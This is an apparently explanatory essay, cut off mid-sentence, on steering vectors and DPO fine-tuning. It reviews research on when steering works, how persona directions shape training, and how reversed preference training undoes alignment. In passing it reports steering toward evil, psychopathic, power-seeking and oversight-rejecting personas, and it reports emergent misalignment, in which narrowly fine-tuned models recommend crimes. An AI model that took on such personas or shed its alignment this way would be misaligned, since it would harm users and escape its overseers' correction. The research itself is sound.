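A steering vector can strengthen a trait on average and still weaken it on a third of prompts. It can also work well at a modest strength and turn the model's answers into nonsense at a higher one. The average effect, the reliability from prompt to prompt and the strength at which text quality falls are therefore separate things to predict. In small models answering multiple-choice questions, the geometry predicts the average effect and the overall failure rate fairly well. It is much less useful for predicting which prompts will fail or how strong the steering can be before text quality falls.

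### Averages that hide reversals

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They computed a difference of means for each of 40 datasets, mostly from the model-written collection described earlier, and steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that fits the trait minus its score for the other answer. They measured this score difference at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A negative slope means that steering towards the trait moves the answer away from it.

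On several datasets, almost half of the prompts had a negative slope. One cause was the letter labelling the answer. The model was easier to steer towards the fitting answer when that answer was "B" on a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was "A" on one about self-awareness. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors, but this doesn't guarantee that a vector favours neither letter. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the model's leaning towards the trait and also adds 3 in favour of "B". The leaning rises by 4 when "B" is the fitting answer and falls by 2 when "A" is. With equal numbers of each, the leaning rises by 1 on average, even though it falls on half of the prompts.

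Answer labels explained much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy in the other, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

### Directional agreement

Braun looked for the reason in the activations. He used the same 36 datasets and Llama 2 model as in his comparison of prompt types. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations for question i, and s the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is their average cosine with s:

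directional agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, s)

Directional agreement is 1 if every pair differs in the same direction. The second predictor, d′, is measured along the line that joins the two means. The two predictors can give different results because directional agreement compares two versions of the same question, while d′ also counts variation between questions.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, gives the main figures.

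| | Six most steerable datasets | Six least steerable datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Average change in leaning | +2.74 | +0.29 |
| Prompts that moved the wrong way | 17.5% | 48.3% |

Across all 36 datasets, directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average change and −0.78 with the share of prompts that moved the wrong way. d′ also correlated significantly with both, and had a correlation of 0.71 with directional agreement.

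Openness, conscientiousness and liberal politics were all in the more steerable half. Narcissism, opposition to legal abortion and average utilitarianism were among the nine least steerable. Im and Li had also ranked average utilitarianism as the least distinct of five behaviours.

With 36 datasets, a measured correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.87. The uncertainty is probably larger, because some of the datasets are closely related. For example, three of the nine most steerable datasets concern the model's awareness of what it is.

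Braun also computed d′ along the directions found by two kinds of probe, and even the least steerable datasets separated almost completely. This is unsurprising because he measured separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the probes.

### The same vector in a tight and a scattered dataset

Suppose two datasets contain two pairs each, and the mean difference is (4, 0) in both. Steering adds (4, 0) to the activation for the non-fitting answer. We can then check how close the result is to the activation for the fitting answer.

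| Dataset | Pair's difference | Cosine with (4, 0) | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | (4, 1) | 0.97 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Tight | (4, −1) | 0.97 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Scattered | (10, 6) | 0.86 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Scattered | (−2, −6) | −0.32 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

In the tight dataset, directional agreement is 0.97 and the vector moves both activations most of the way to their targets. In the scattered dataset, agreement is 0.27, and the vector moves one activation only part of the way to its target and the other further away from its own.

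Scatter alone can't make an answer reverse, though. If the model's leaning were one fixed weighted sum of the coordinates, adding (4, 0) would change it by the same amount on every prompt. Prompts can respond in opposite ways only if later layers process them differently. Suppose the leaning on each question depends on the activation's position along that question's own difference. The differences' dot products with (4, 0) are 16 for both tight pairs, and 40 and −8 for the scattered ones, so adding (4, 0) moves the last answer the wrong way. Low directional agreement may indicate that the leaning depends on different directions for different questions, with no single direction for the behaviour.

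Directional agreement is an average over a dataset, so it predicts how many prompts will reverse but not which ones. Tan and colleagues' answer labels are more useful for identifying those prompts, but only on some datasets.

### A correlation with other possible causes

Braun says that his evidence is correlational. He suggests that a coherent linear representation of a behaviour produces both high agreement and reliable steering. Testing this would require shaping a model's representations during training, which he considers infeasible at present.

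Braun's measurements suggest another explanation for part of the result. He added each steering vector at its natural length, so the datasets with low agreement also received a weaker push. Scattered differences partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a short vector. If all the differences have the same length L, directional agreement equals the length of the steering vector s divided by L, because the average projection of the differences onto s is the length of s. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

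This could explain some of the correlation with the average effect, but it explains the reversals poorly, because a weaker push in the same direction should shrink the effect without changing its sign. The −0.78 correlation is therefore the more convincing of the two.

Braun's comparison of prompt types comes closest to testing agreement directly. When he put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question, instead of supplying the answer at the end, the differences became much more alike, and ten pairs were enough for a nearly stable vector on most datasets. But these vectors had a smaller average effect, and they still reversed 26–29% of prompts, compared with 33% for the standard format. A likely reason is that the same instruction adds a similar difference to every pair, whatever the question. Agreement can help to rank behaviours measured with one prompt format, but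 raising it by changing the format does little to improve steering.

### Output alignment

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) starts from the model's output instead of differences between examples. The logit lens applies the model's output step, which scores every token, to an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Billa's measure, here called output alignment, is the share of prompts for which the lens gives the correct answer. For prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the lens was right at most 28% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, an output alignment of 0.28.

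The argument for this measure is that the output step is approximately linear, so adding a vector v to an activation should change the token scores by roughly the scores the output step gives v alone. If the output step gives "France" a high score for v alone, adding v makes "France" more likely.

A difference of means can miss a concept that is present in the activations. In an extreme case, suppose the positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the coordinates always identifies the class, but both means are (0, 0), so their difference is zero.

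To detect such cases, Billa trained a small network to correct each activation before the output step. At layer 15 of Gemma's 26 layers, this corrected lens was right on more than 70% of prompts in all five families of questions tested, including arithmetic and word opposites. The plain lens was never right, and steering had no effect. Billa concludes that the concepts were present in a non-linear form. On this account, when even the corrected lens fails, the concept isn't present yet and no method can steer it.

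"Present" may be too strong. For sequences such as the days of the week, the corrected lens was already right on most prompts at layer 1, where the model has done very little processing. The added network may itself have learned which day comes next.

The main test used 24 families of factual questions, each with two possible answers, about 22 prompts per answer and a consistent template. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each family's highest alignment at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 0.77, but typically changed probabilities by less than 0.01 for concepts related to odd and even numbers, whose alignment was below 0.05. The correlation remained high when Billa left out families with an alignment of 0.1 or less, at 0.84 in Llama and 0.86 in Qwen 7B, although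 only 13 or 14 families remained.

These correlations are high, but the conditions were narrow. When Billa compared concepts that differed in prompt format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Personas and values differ from one another at least as much as those concepts do, and none of them can be reduced to a single correct token.

Alignment also partly measures whether the model can answer correctly. The lens was rarely right on prompts that the model got wrong, and a model that can't distinguish odd numbers from even ones may be hard to steer on parity for that reason alone. Alignment in Gemma 2 2B also predicted steering in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.88, about as well as Llama's own alignment did, so concepts can be screened on a small model with little compute. The result also suggests, as Tan and colleagues' results do, that much of the predictable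 variation in steering comes from the concept rather than from the geometry of one network.

### Preference, utility and steering strength

To study what happens as steering gets stronger, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separated a model's preference for a trait from its ability to give a usable answer. They took matched pairs of answers, one showing the trait (T) and one showing its opposite (O), and computed two quantities from their probabilities:

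preference = log( P(T) / P(O) )

utility = log( U / (1 − U) ), where U = P(T) + P(O)

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.2. Preference is 0 and utility is −0.4. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 for T and 0.01 for the other answer, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −2.2. T is now nine times as likely as the other answer but less than half as likely as before, because most of the two answers' probability has moved to other text.

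Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. Preference rose in proportion to steering strength at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. The curves had much the same shape when the researchers changed the model's weights and scaled that change, so the trade-off between preference and utility isn't specific to steering vectors.

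They explain this geometrically, assuming that training leaves activations near a certain region and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. A small push changes preference while keeping the activation close to the region, but a large push moves it out. Curves derived from this assumption fit the data well. However, they are functions of steering strength rather than measured distance from the region, and other reasons for a gradual decline could produce a similar shape. The utility measure is also strict, because a fluent answer that matches neither T nor O counts as a failure.

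This account is compatible with the curved steering paths described earlier, and with activation capping, which leaves activations unchanged if they are already in range. The account doesn't predict the maximum safe strength for a new vector, so an engineer still has to find it by raising the strength and reading the output.

Billa found that a concept's output alignment partly predicts the collateral damage from steering. He divided the gain in the target answer's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Concepts with higher output alignment had higher ratios, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. For traits, the angles between vectors have predicted side effects less well. The side effects mostly remained after researchers made the vectors perpendicular.

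### Where to add the vector

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured how much steering reduces the quality of free text. They used Chen and colleagues' persona-vector procedure to steer Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for coherence and for how strongly they showed the trait.

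Amplifying a persona reduced coherence sooner and more steeply than suppressing it did. Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect this loss. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except the one that invents facts, even at steering strengths that made the model's free text incoherent. Instruction-following scores declined, but only after coherence was lost. A knowledge test alone is therefore not enough to show that steering leaves a model's abilities intact.

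The researchers then looked for a better place to intervene by computing a persona vector at every layer and measuring the angles between the vectors. The vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention step (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. To find which attention heads in that step caused the turn, they took the dot product of each head's contribution with the persona vector for the whole step. In each model, the same three heads stood out for every persona.

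Steering only these heads produced the personas with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. The geometry identified where to intervene, and the intervention worked, so the evidence here is more than correlational.

The reason is less certain. Izawa and colleagues propose that steering the residual stream amplifies unrelated information accumulated there. But adding a fixed vector doesn't amplify what is already in the stream. Any unwanted content would have to be in the vector itself, for instance because evil answers also differ from ordinary ones in length or vocabulary, and a vector from three heads may contain less of it. Izawa and colleagues call these heads "Style Modulation Heads" and report that they have little effect on factual content. Steering them might therefore make a model sound evil without changing its choices.

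Izawa and colleagues' results also suggest that using output alignment, as it stands, would lead to the wrong layer for a persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment for factual answers peaked at layers 25 to 31, far beyond layer 14. Billa's own refusal demonstration worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, which he attributes to how well the activations separated rather than to alignment.

### Free text and larger models

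Directional agreement and d′ have been tested as predictors only on multiple-choice questions, where the outcome is a change in the scores of two tokens. Even there, a rise of 2.74 in the model's leaning changes its answer only if the leaning started between −2.74 and 0. In free text, the vector acts on hundreds of tokens in turn, and each one affects the next. In Cao and colleagues' buried gold example, the model chose the dishonest letter but then wrote an honest answer, which suggests that multiple-choice results may not always hold in free text.

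Persona vectors can change free text, but no comparison across many traits has tested whether traits with higher directional agreement can be steered more reliably when the model writes whole answers. Braun expects his findings to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector, but is unsure about methods that also multiply the activation by a matrix.

The evidence on model size is encouraging but limited to fairly small models. In the Pythia family, Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no gain beyond 2.8 billion. Over the same range, the correlation between output alignment and the steering effect rose from 0.42 to 0.86, so output alignment predicted steering better in the larger models. The finding that vectors which fit Schwartz's circle also transfer between values as expected comes from models of 8 and 9 billion parameters.

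*Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three steering methods that don't use persona vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It found that effectiveness varied substantially from model to model. This result may not apply directly to persona vectors. But Tan and colleagues based their conclusion that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset on two models, so it may not hold across so wide a range.

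## What does the geometry predict about preference fine-tuning?

Shawn Im and Yixuan Li worked out how the arrangement of a model's activations before training affects the speed of DPO, a preference fine-tuning method that needs no separate reward model. In experiments with small open models that answer yes or no, behaviours with widely separated clusters of activations were the fastest to learn, and each value took longer to learn when the training data contained many others. However, those models don't meet the conditions of the theorem meant to guarantee success on new examples. Other researchers have described DPO as adding one fixed vector to the activations, which can be true for only some kinds of preference.

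### The loss and the reward margin

For each pair of a preferred answer (w) and a rejected one (l), DPO computes a reward margin r and a loss:

r = β [ log(P(w)/P(l)) − log(P₀(w)/P₀(l)) ]

loss = −log σ(r)

P is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, P₀ is that probability before training, and β is a scale factor. At the start of training, P equals P₀, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69. Raising a margin to 1.1 lowers its loss to 0.29.

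A positive margin means only that the model has moved towards the preferred answer. Suppose the preferred answer is "yes", and the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no". If training changes these to 0.3 and 0.6, the odds of "yes" over "no" rise fourfold and the margin is 0.14 with β = 0.1, but the model still answers "no".

### How one example changes another's margin

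To follow the margins during training, Im and Li made two simplifications. Each answer is a single token, and training changes only the last layer, so the activations that enter that layer stay fixed. The last layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the activation x with a weight vector for that token. Training on N examples then changes the margin of example j at a rate proportional to

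(β²/N) Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · sᵢⱼ · (xᵢ·xⱼ)

The factor σ(−rᵢ) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as example i's margin grows, so examples the model has already learned count for less. The factor sᵢⱼ compares the answers. It is 2 if the two examples have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if these are swapped, 1 or −1 if the examples share only one token, and 0 if they share none. The last factor is the dot product of the two activations. An example therefore helps another most when both call for the same answer and their activations are long and point the same way.

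Suppose a statement that fits a persona has the activation (2, 1) and should get "yes", while one that doesn't fit has (2, −1) and should get "no". The first statement contributes 2 × 5 = 10 to its own margin, where 5 is the dot product of its activation with itself. The second contributes −2 × 3 = −6 to the same margin, because the activations are similar (their dot product is 3) but the answers are opposite. The total of 4 comes entirely from the second coordinate, because the first is the same for both statements and its effects cancel.

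They cancel only because the data is balanced. With three copies of the first statement and one of the second, the second statement's margin changes by 10 − 18 = −8, and the model initially learns to say "yes" to everything.

Other preference losses change only the factor σ(−rᵢ), so Im and Li expect similar results for methods that use them. For SLiC, which has a hinge-shaped loss, their version of this factor is 1 until the margin reaches 1, and 0 after that.

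### Distance between clusters and speed of learning

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li applied this kind of analysis to one behaviour at a time. Preference distinguishability is the distance D between the mean activations of statements that should get "yes" and those that should get "no". The first training step changes the last layer's weights in proportion to the difference between these two means. Researchers also use this difference as a steering vector to change activations directly, whereas here it changes how the last layer maps activations to outputs.

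Their first theorem gives an upper limit on how far the weights can move in t steps. The limit is proportional to ηtD/√d, where η is the learning rate and d is the activation size. The weights therefore can't change quickly for a behaviour with a small D, though they may also change slowly for one with a large D. The first training step gives a more direct reason to expect learning speed to depend on D. The average margin initially grows in proportion to D², because D affects both how far the weights move and how much that movement separates the two groups. Doubling the distance D should therefore make early learning four times as fast.

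Im and Li tested this on the five behaviours from the Persona dataset that they had ranked by distinguishability, from average utilitarianism to Buddhism. When they trained only the last layer of Llama 2 7B, the weights changed roughly linearly with the number of steps, and both the weights and the loss changed faster for the more distinguishable behaviours. The loss followed the same pattern when they trained all the layers for one pass through the data, which their theory doesn't cover. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

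Five behaviours are a small sample of the 135 in the dataset, and they differ in other ways, such as vocabulary. Measuring D and learning speed for all 135 would show how strongly the two are related and whether D predicts speed better than d′ does.

The two measures might predict different things, because D determines how fast the average margin grows, while accuracy also depends on spread. If the clusters are widely scattered, the loss could fall quickly while many individual statements stayed on the wrong side of the model's boundary between "yes" and "no". A second pair of theorems covers accuracy. If the clusters are tight enough, the boundary turns towards the difference of means at a guaranteed minimum rate. After a certain number of steps, the model classifies correctly at least as many examples as the difference of means separates by a wide enough margin.

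### Priority levels

Real preference data covers many behaviours. Let bᵢ be the difference of means for behaviour i. The first update moves the weights in proportion to the average of these vectors, b̄, and the average gain for behaviour i is proportional to b̄·bᵢ. Im and Li divide this dot product by the lengths of b̄ and the longest bᵢ, and call the result the priority level.

The table shows what happens with two behaviours whose differences of means have lengths 4 and 1.

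| Cosine between the two | Gain, stronger behaviour | Gain, weaker behaviour | Priority levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.97 and 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.98 and 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.97 and −0.07 |

If the two directions are perpendicular, the stronger behaviour gains 16 times as much as the weaker one. With a cosine of 0.5, the weaker behaviour benefits from training on the stronger one, and the ratio falls to 6. With a cosine of −0.5, the weaker behaviour initially gets worse. This happens whenever the cosine is below minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one, which here means below −0.25.

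The disadvantage may not last, because the stronger behaviour's examples get less weight in the gradient as their margins grow. With a cosine of −0.5, the weaker behaviour starts to improve once σ(−r) for the stronger behaviour falls below half its value for the weaker one, which happens when the stronger behaviour's margin reaches roughly 1.1. A short training run could end before then.

A developer could also give the weaker behaviour more examples. With six times as many, both behaviours in the last row would gain equally at first. With more than eight times as many, the stronger one would get worse.

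Im and Li trained Llama 2 7B on two pairs of behaviours. The first pair, risk-seeking and acting as if one wants to help humans without caring about it, had a large gap in priority. The second, a desire to influence the world and belief in Islam, had a small gap. The loss for the higher-priority behaviour fell clearly faster in the first pair, while the two losses fell almost together in the second. This pattern held whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model.

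This fits the prediction, but two pairs are too few to separate the effect of length from that of angle. A sharper test would keep the lengths equal and vary the cosine, or check for the temporary decline when two directions strongly oppose each other. The prediction matters in practice because Im and Li's theory implies that DPO favours whatever is easiest to distinguish, whether or not developers consider it important. For example, a rule against helping with rare but serious harms could be a short vector in a dataset dominated by long ones.

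### Wider separation after training

When Im and Li trained the whole model, the activations changed too. For every behaviour they examined, the two groups of activations generally moved further apart, and their variance shrank relative to the distance between them. A likely reason is that the loss falls fastest when the activations of statements that should get "yes" move in the direction that raises the score of "yes" over "no", and the other activations move the opposite way. For example, if the group means start at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and each moves 0.5 units away from the other, the distance between them grows from 2 to 3.

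The drawback of this wider separation is that it also makes the opposite preferences faster to learn. Early learning speed is proportional to the square of the distance between the groups, so increasing the distance from 2 to 3 makes early learning 2.25 times as fast, whichever group should get "yes". Im and Li tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, then training both the original Llama 2 7B and a version that had already been through DPO. The loss fell much faster in the DPO-trained version for both average utilitarianism and Buddhism. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

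How fast the loss falls doesn't by itself show that the trained model reaches the opposite behaviour sooner. If the loss measures change from each model's own starting point, as it usually does in DPO, the trained model has to change more to reach that behaviour. In a second, more relevant experiment, Im and Li used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, and found that the early steps of reversed training mostly undid the alignment training.

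Later training doesn't always widen the separation, though. Instruction tuning, which often includes more than preference data, increased the separation of some moral foundations in the studies described earlier and reduced it for others.

### Many values at once

Im and Li's second line of work asks how DPO copes with a growing number of values. Im and Li first posted the paper in August 2024 and later revised it as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The theory applies the formula for an activation given earlier to K values, each with a cluster of statements that fit and a cluster that don't:

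x = b ± cᵢ + noise

The vectors cᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to the shared component b and to one another, though an extension allows cosines up to 0.5 between them. The noise has variance v² in every direction. Each cluster has Q training examples, for a total of N = 2KQ. Because every cᵢ has the same length, this theory leaves out the differences in distinguishability that the earlier paper studies.

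In this setting, Im and Li prove that every training example's margin grows at a rate of at least Qβ²/(4N) early in training. Substituting N = 2KQ gives β²/(8K), so the guaranteed rate is inversely proportional to K, the number of values. This is because each update averages over all the examples, but only one in K concerns any given value, and training on one value doesn't help with values perpendicular to it. With 16 values, each therefore gets a sixteenth of the update it would get alone.

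The slowdown is per step, not per example. Sixteen values also bring sixteen times as much data, so at a fixed batch size, one pass through the data takes sixteen times as many steps. In the theory, each value receives about as much training per pass as it would alone, so the slower rate per step doesn't mean that many values are hard to combine in one model.

### Tests with up to 16 personas

Im and Li treated personas as values and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them, using 90% of each persona's statements for training and the held-out 10% for testing. After the same number of steps, margins on both the training and held-out statements were larger with fewer personas, whether they trained only the last layer or the full model. They repeated the full fine-tuning on two other base models with up to eight personas. In the table, error is the share of held-out statements the model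 got wrong after training.

| Personas (K) | Mistral 7B, error | Mistral 7B, training margin | Qwen3 8B, error | Qwen3 8B, training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

Error rises and the margin falls with every increase in the number of personas, K, as the theory predicts. The size of the drop in margin matches the theory less well. If training had stayed in the early phase and all runs had the same number of steps, the margin with eight personas would be an eighth of the margin with one. The measured margin with eight personas was 87% of the one-persona margin in Mistral and 36% in Qwen.

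The optimiser could explain part of the gap. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which a smaller gradient produces a smaller step. For full fine-tuning, Im and Li used AdamW, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients and so offsets much of the slowdown.

The margins are also surprisingly large. With the stated β of 0.01, a margin of 1.99 means the log-odds of the preferred answer rose by 199, far more than is needed to make a one-word answer nearly certain. Either training continued well past that point, or the reported margins are on a different scale.

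Im and Li also fitted a straight line to error against K, which explained 95% of the variance in Mistral, 97% in Llama and 99% in Qwen. They take this as evidence that the theoretical trend carries over to full fine-tuning. But the Mistral and Qwen lines are each fitted to only four points. A line fitted to the logarithm of K explains about 96% of the variance in both models, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the relationship is linear or logarithmic.

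A bigger problem is that the personas changed along with K. The single persona was rule utilitarianism, the pair was agreeableness and sometimes wanting no human oversight, and the sets of four and eight were different again. Some personas are easier to learn than others, so part of the trend could come from the choice of personas. Tracking one persona while adding others would isolate the effect of K. Agreement among the three models doesn't rule out this explanation if the sets were the same for all three.

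### Does the guarantee apply?

Im and Li also prove a limit on the error rate for new examples. In an earlier version of the paper, the limit was

error ≤ 2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4)/6)

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. Even for a single value, that takes about 5.6 billion examples per cluster. The September 2025 revision has a much better limit:

error ≤ 2KQ² exp(−Q/45)

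This limit drops below 1 at about 608 examples per cluster for one value and about 750 for 16 values. The experiments used 450, which gives a limit of about 18 for one value, too high to rule anything out.

A tighter form of the bound, in the appendix, depends on how many values share an answer token. For a single value, this bound is far below 1 with 450 examples, so the number of examples isn't the obstacle. If five values share answers, the theorem needs roughly 3,000 examples per cluster to hold with any positive probability. Both figures assume that an unspecified constant in the proof isn't very small.

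The other conditions are a more serious problem, because the experiments fail all four in the table.

| Condition | What the theorem requires | What the experiments had |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation | At most 5Q, which is 2,250 | 4,096 in the Llama models |
| Total variance of a cluster, relative to the squared length of cᵢ | At most about 0.009 | At least 0.29 in Llama 2 7B |
| Length of the shared component | A quarter to a half of the length of cᵢ | Probably longer |
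| Answers | Each value shares one answer token with at most four others | All personas share both "yes" and "no" |

The variance figure comes from the measured clusters described earlier. Their total variance was 0.227 when activations had an average length of 1, which leaves a squared length of about 0.77 for the mean. Even if the mean consisted entirely of cᵢ, the ratio would be 0.227/0.77, or 0.29, which is more than 30 times the permitted value.

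Cosines between activations for different personas were high before centring, so the shared component b is probably too long. If b were at most half as long as cᵢ, those cosines could be no higher than 0.2.

The models in the experiments mostly classified new statements correctly despite failing these conditions, so DPO can work on new examples even when the theorem can't explain why.

The trend with K follows from a much simpler argument, which doesn't require the limits on variance or activation size. If each persona has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" statements, the shared component cancels in the margin formula, regardless of its length or how many personas use the same two answers. Perpendicular directions then contribute nothing to one another, and averaging over K personas gives the factor of 1/K.

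Im and Li's theorem gives an upper bound on the error. Under its conditions, it is enough for the number of examples per value to grow with the logarithm of the number of values. Im and Li describe this as a scaling law in which the number of examples must grow at that rate, but showing that fewer examples wouldn't be enough would require a lower bound on the error.

### Does DPO add a fixed vector?

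If DPO moved every activation by the same vector, developers could replace the training with steering. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, attribute a version of this idea to Raina and colleagues (2025) and examine how far it holds. The starting point is an exact equation for one token:

log P(w) − log P(l) = h·(u_w − u_l)

Here h is the final activation, and u_w and u_l are the output weights for the preferred and rejected tokens. The quickest way to favour w is to move h along u_w − u_l. The further claim is an approximation, that over many examples DPO adds roughly the same vector to every activation:

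h_DPO ≈ h + αd*

Jafari and colleagues point out that the first equation doesn't imply the second. The direction u_w − u_l changes whenever the two tokens change, so a common direction d* requires an additional assumption that the model behaves almost linearly near its starting point.

The Persona dataset is a counterexample at the last layer. Adding a fixed vector there changes the score of "yes" relative to "no" by the same amount for every statement, so a vector that favors "yes" helps the statements that should get "yes" and harms the ones that should get "no". Training the last layer's weights avoids this problem because the change in score depends on the activation. If the weights move by 0.5 times the difference of means (0, 2), the score of "yes" rises by 1 for the activation (2, 1) and falls by 1 for (2, −1). A fixed vector at an earlier layer could work only if later layers turned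 it into opposite effects for the two groups.

The approximation is more plausible when the preferred answer has the same quality whatever the prompt, for example when it is always the more polite of the two. All the pushes then have something in common that a single vector could capture. Whether DPO resembles steering would therefore depend on the preference. A fixed vector could represent a general style, but at the last layer it could not represent a rule such as "agree with these claims and reject those".

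Results from Jafari and colleagues suggest something similar. They used DPO to train small add-ons to the attention steps of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on preference pairs covering a wide range of concepts. For each of 150 other concepts, they averaged the add-on's changes to the activations and took the cosine between this average and the concept's difference of means. The cosine was higher for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format, than for concepts that depend on the content, such as how an argument is framed or a discussion develops.

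A low cosine doesn't rule out a different fixed vector, as they acknowledge. A high cosine doesn't show that the shift is fixed either, because averaging hides differences between prompts. If the activation moves by (3, 1) on one prompt and (3, −1) on another, the average is (3, 0), which could match the difference of means perfectly. A more direct test would be to report what share of the movement the average accounts for, which in this example is 9/10 of the squared length.

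The experiment also uses one add-on for many concepts, which receives the concept's name along with the prompt. An ordinary DPO run on a single dataset might produce a more uniform shift.

### Training a vector on preferences

Several methods use a preference loss to train a vector directly, which avoids the question of what DPO does to the activations. BiPO, the method from Cao and colleagues described earlier, trains only the vector. *YaPO* (2026) places two later methods, RePS and its own, in the same line of work. RePS drops the comparison with the starting model from the loss. YaPO trains a sparse vector over a sparse autoencoder's dictionary features, so a researcher can inspect the limited number of features that make up the vector.

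These methods show that a preference loss can produce a usable vector, but not that adding the vector has the same effect as full preference training. One reason to doubt that it does is that BiPO's vectors steered less well than a plain difference of means in the earlier comparison on Schwartz's values. If DPO amounted to adding one vector, a vector trained with almost the same loss should be hard to beat.

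Jafari and colleagues argue that a single vector is an information bottleneck because it has to encode every distinction in the preference data. The effect of their add-ons varies with context, and one set per model works for all concepts. On AxBench, a test of steering towards arbitrary concepts, the add-ons for Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.55, compared with 1.32 for prompting, the strongest published method. On a test of the Big Five traits, the scores for all six models were within 0.06 points of the reference method's. Both methods scored above 4.9 out of 5, so the test left almost no room for improvement.

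Neither comparison measures the bottleneck, because the AxBench reference wasn't a vector and the personality scores were too close to the maximum. A direct test would train a vector and a DPO model on the same pairs. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) includes both methods as baselines for making a model endorse a chosen value less. For DPO, it trains one small add-on per value on survey statements, with the answer that rejects the value marked as preferred. For steering, it adds the difference between negative and positive activations to either the residual stream or the output of an attention step. Comparing the steered and DPO models' activations and answers on the same prompts would show whether DPO had learned the steering vector or lowered the score in some other way.

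### Longer answers and reinforcement learning

In a longer answer, the single-token analysis applies exactly only at the first token where the preferred and rejected answers differ. Suppose the preferred answer is "The bill is fair" and the rejected one is "The bill is unjust". The first three words are the same in both, so their effects on the last layer's weights cancel. At the fourth word, the activation is the same but the next token differs, which is the case the formula covers. After that, the two answers have different activations, so there is no longer a single dot product to compute.

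Im and Li derive a formula for the later tokens but have no guarantee for them. The formula still contains dot products between activations, along with terms for the probability the model assigns to each token and how similar its predictions are at different positions. Distinguishability is also harder to define for these tokens, because the result could depend on which ones a researcher averages over.

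A known problem with DPO on full answers is that training can raise or lower the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers together. Im and Li's analysis suggests this can happen when the same response is preferred in some examples and rejected in others with similar activations, because its probability then changes in nearly the same way in both sets of examples.

The evidence is weaker still for reinforcement learning. Im and Li expect distinguishability to have similar effects there, because DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback have the same best solution under mild assumptions. But their results concern how fast a model learns, and two methods can reach the same solution at different speeds.

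Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the preferred one with probability p. In basic reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it samples, and the expected push towards the preferred answer is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, because the model rarely produces the rewarded answer. In DPO, the data supplies both answers, so the initial push is the same for both values of p. Under reinforcement learning, a model's initial leaning could therefore matter as much as the distance between clusters, and the model could learn two equally distinguishable values at very different speeds.

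## How does fine-tuning shift a model among personas?

Developers also fine-tune models on example responses, with no rejected answers for comparison. This can change much more than the behaviour in the examples. A model trained to write insecure code may start recommending crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that narrow data moves the model along persona directions it already has. Experiments support this explanation for part of the change, but some models also became worse at playing any character consistently.

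### Measuring movement along a persona vector

Chen and colleagues used their persona vectors to track fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model the same questions before and after training and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then projected the change in the average activation onto the persona vector v, scaled to length 1:

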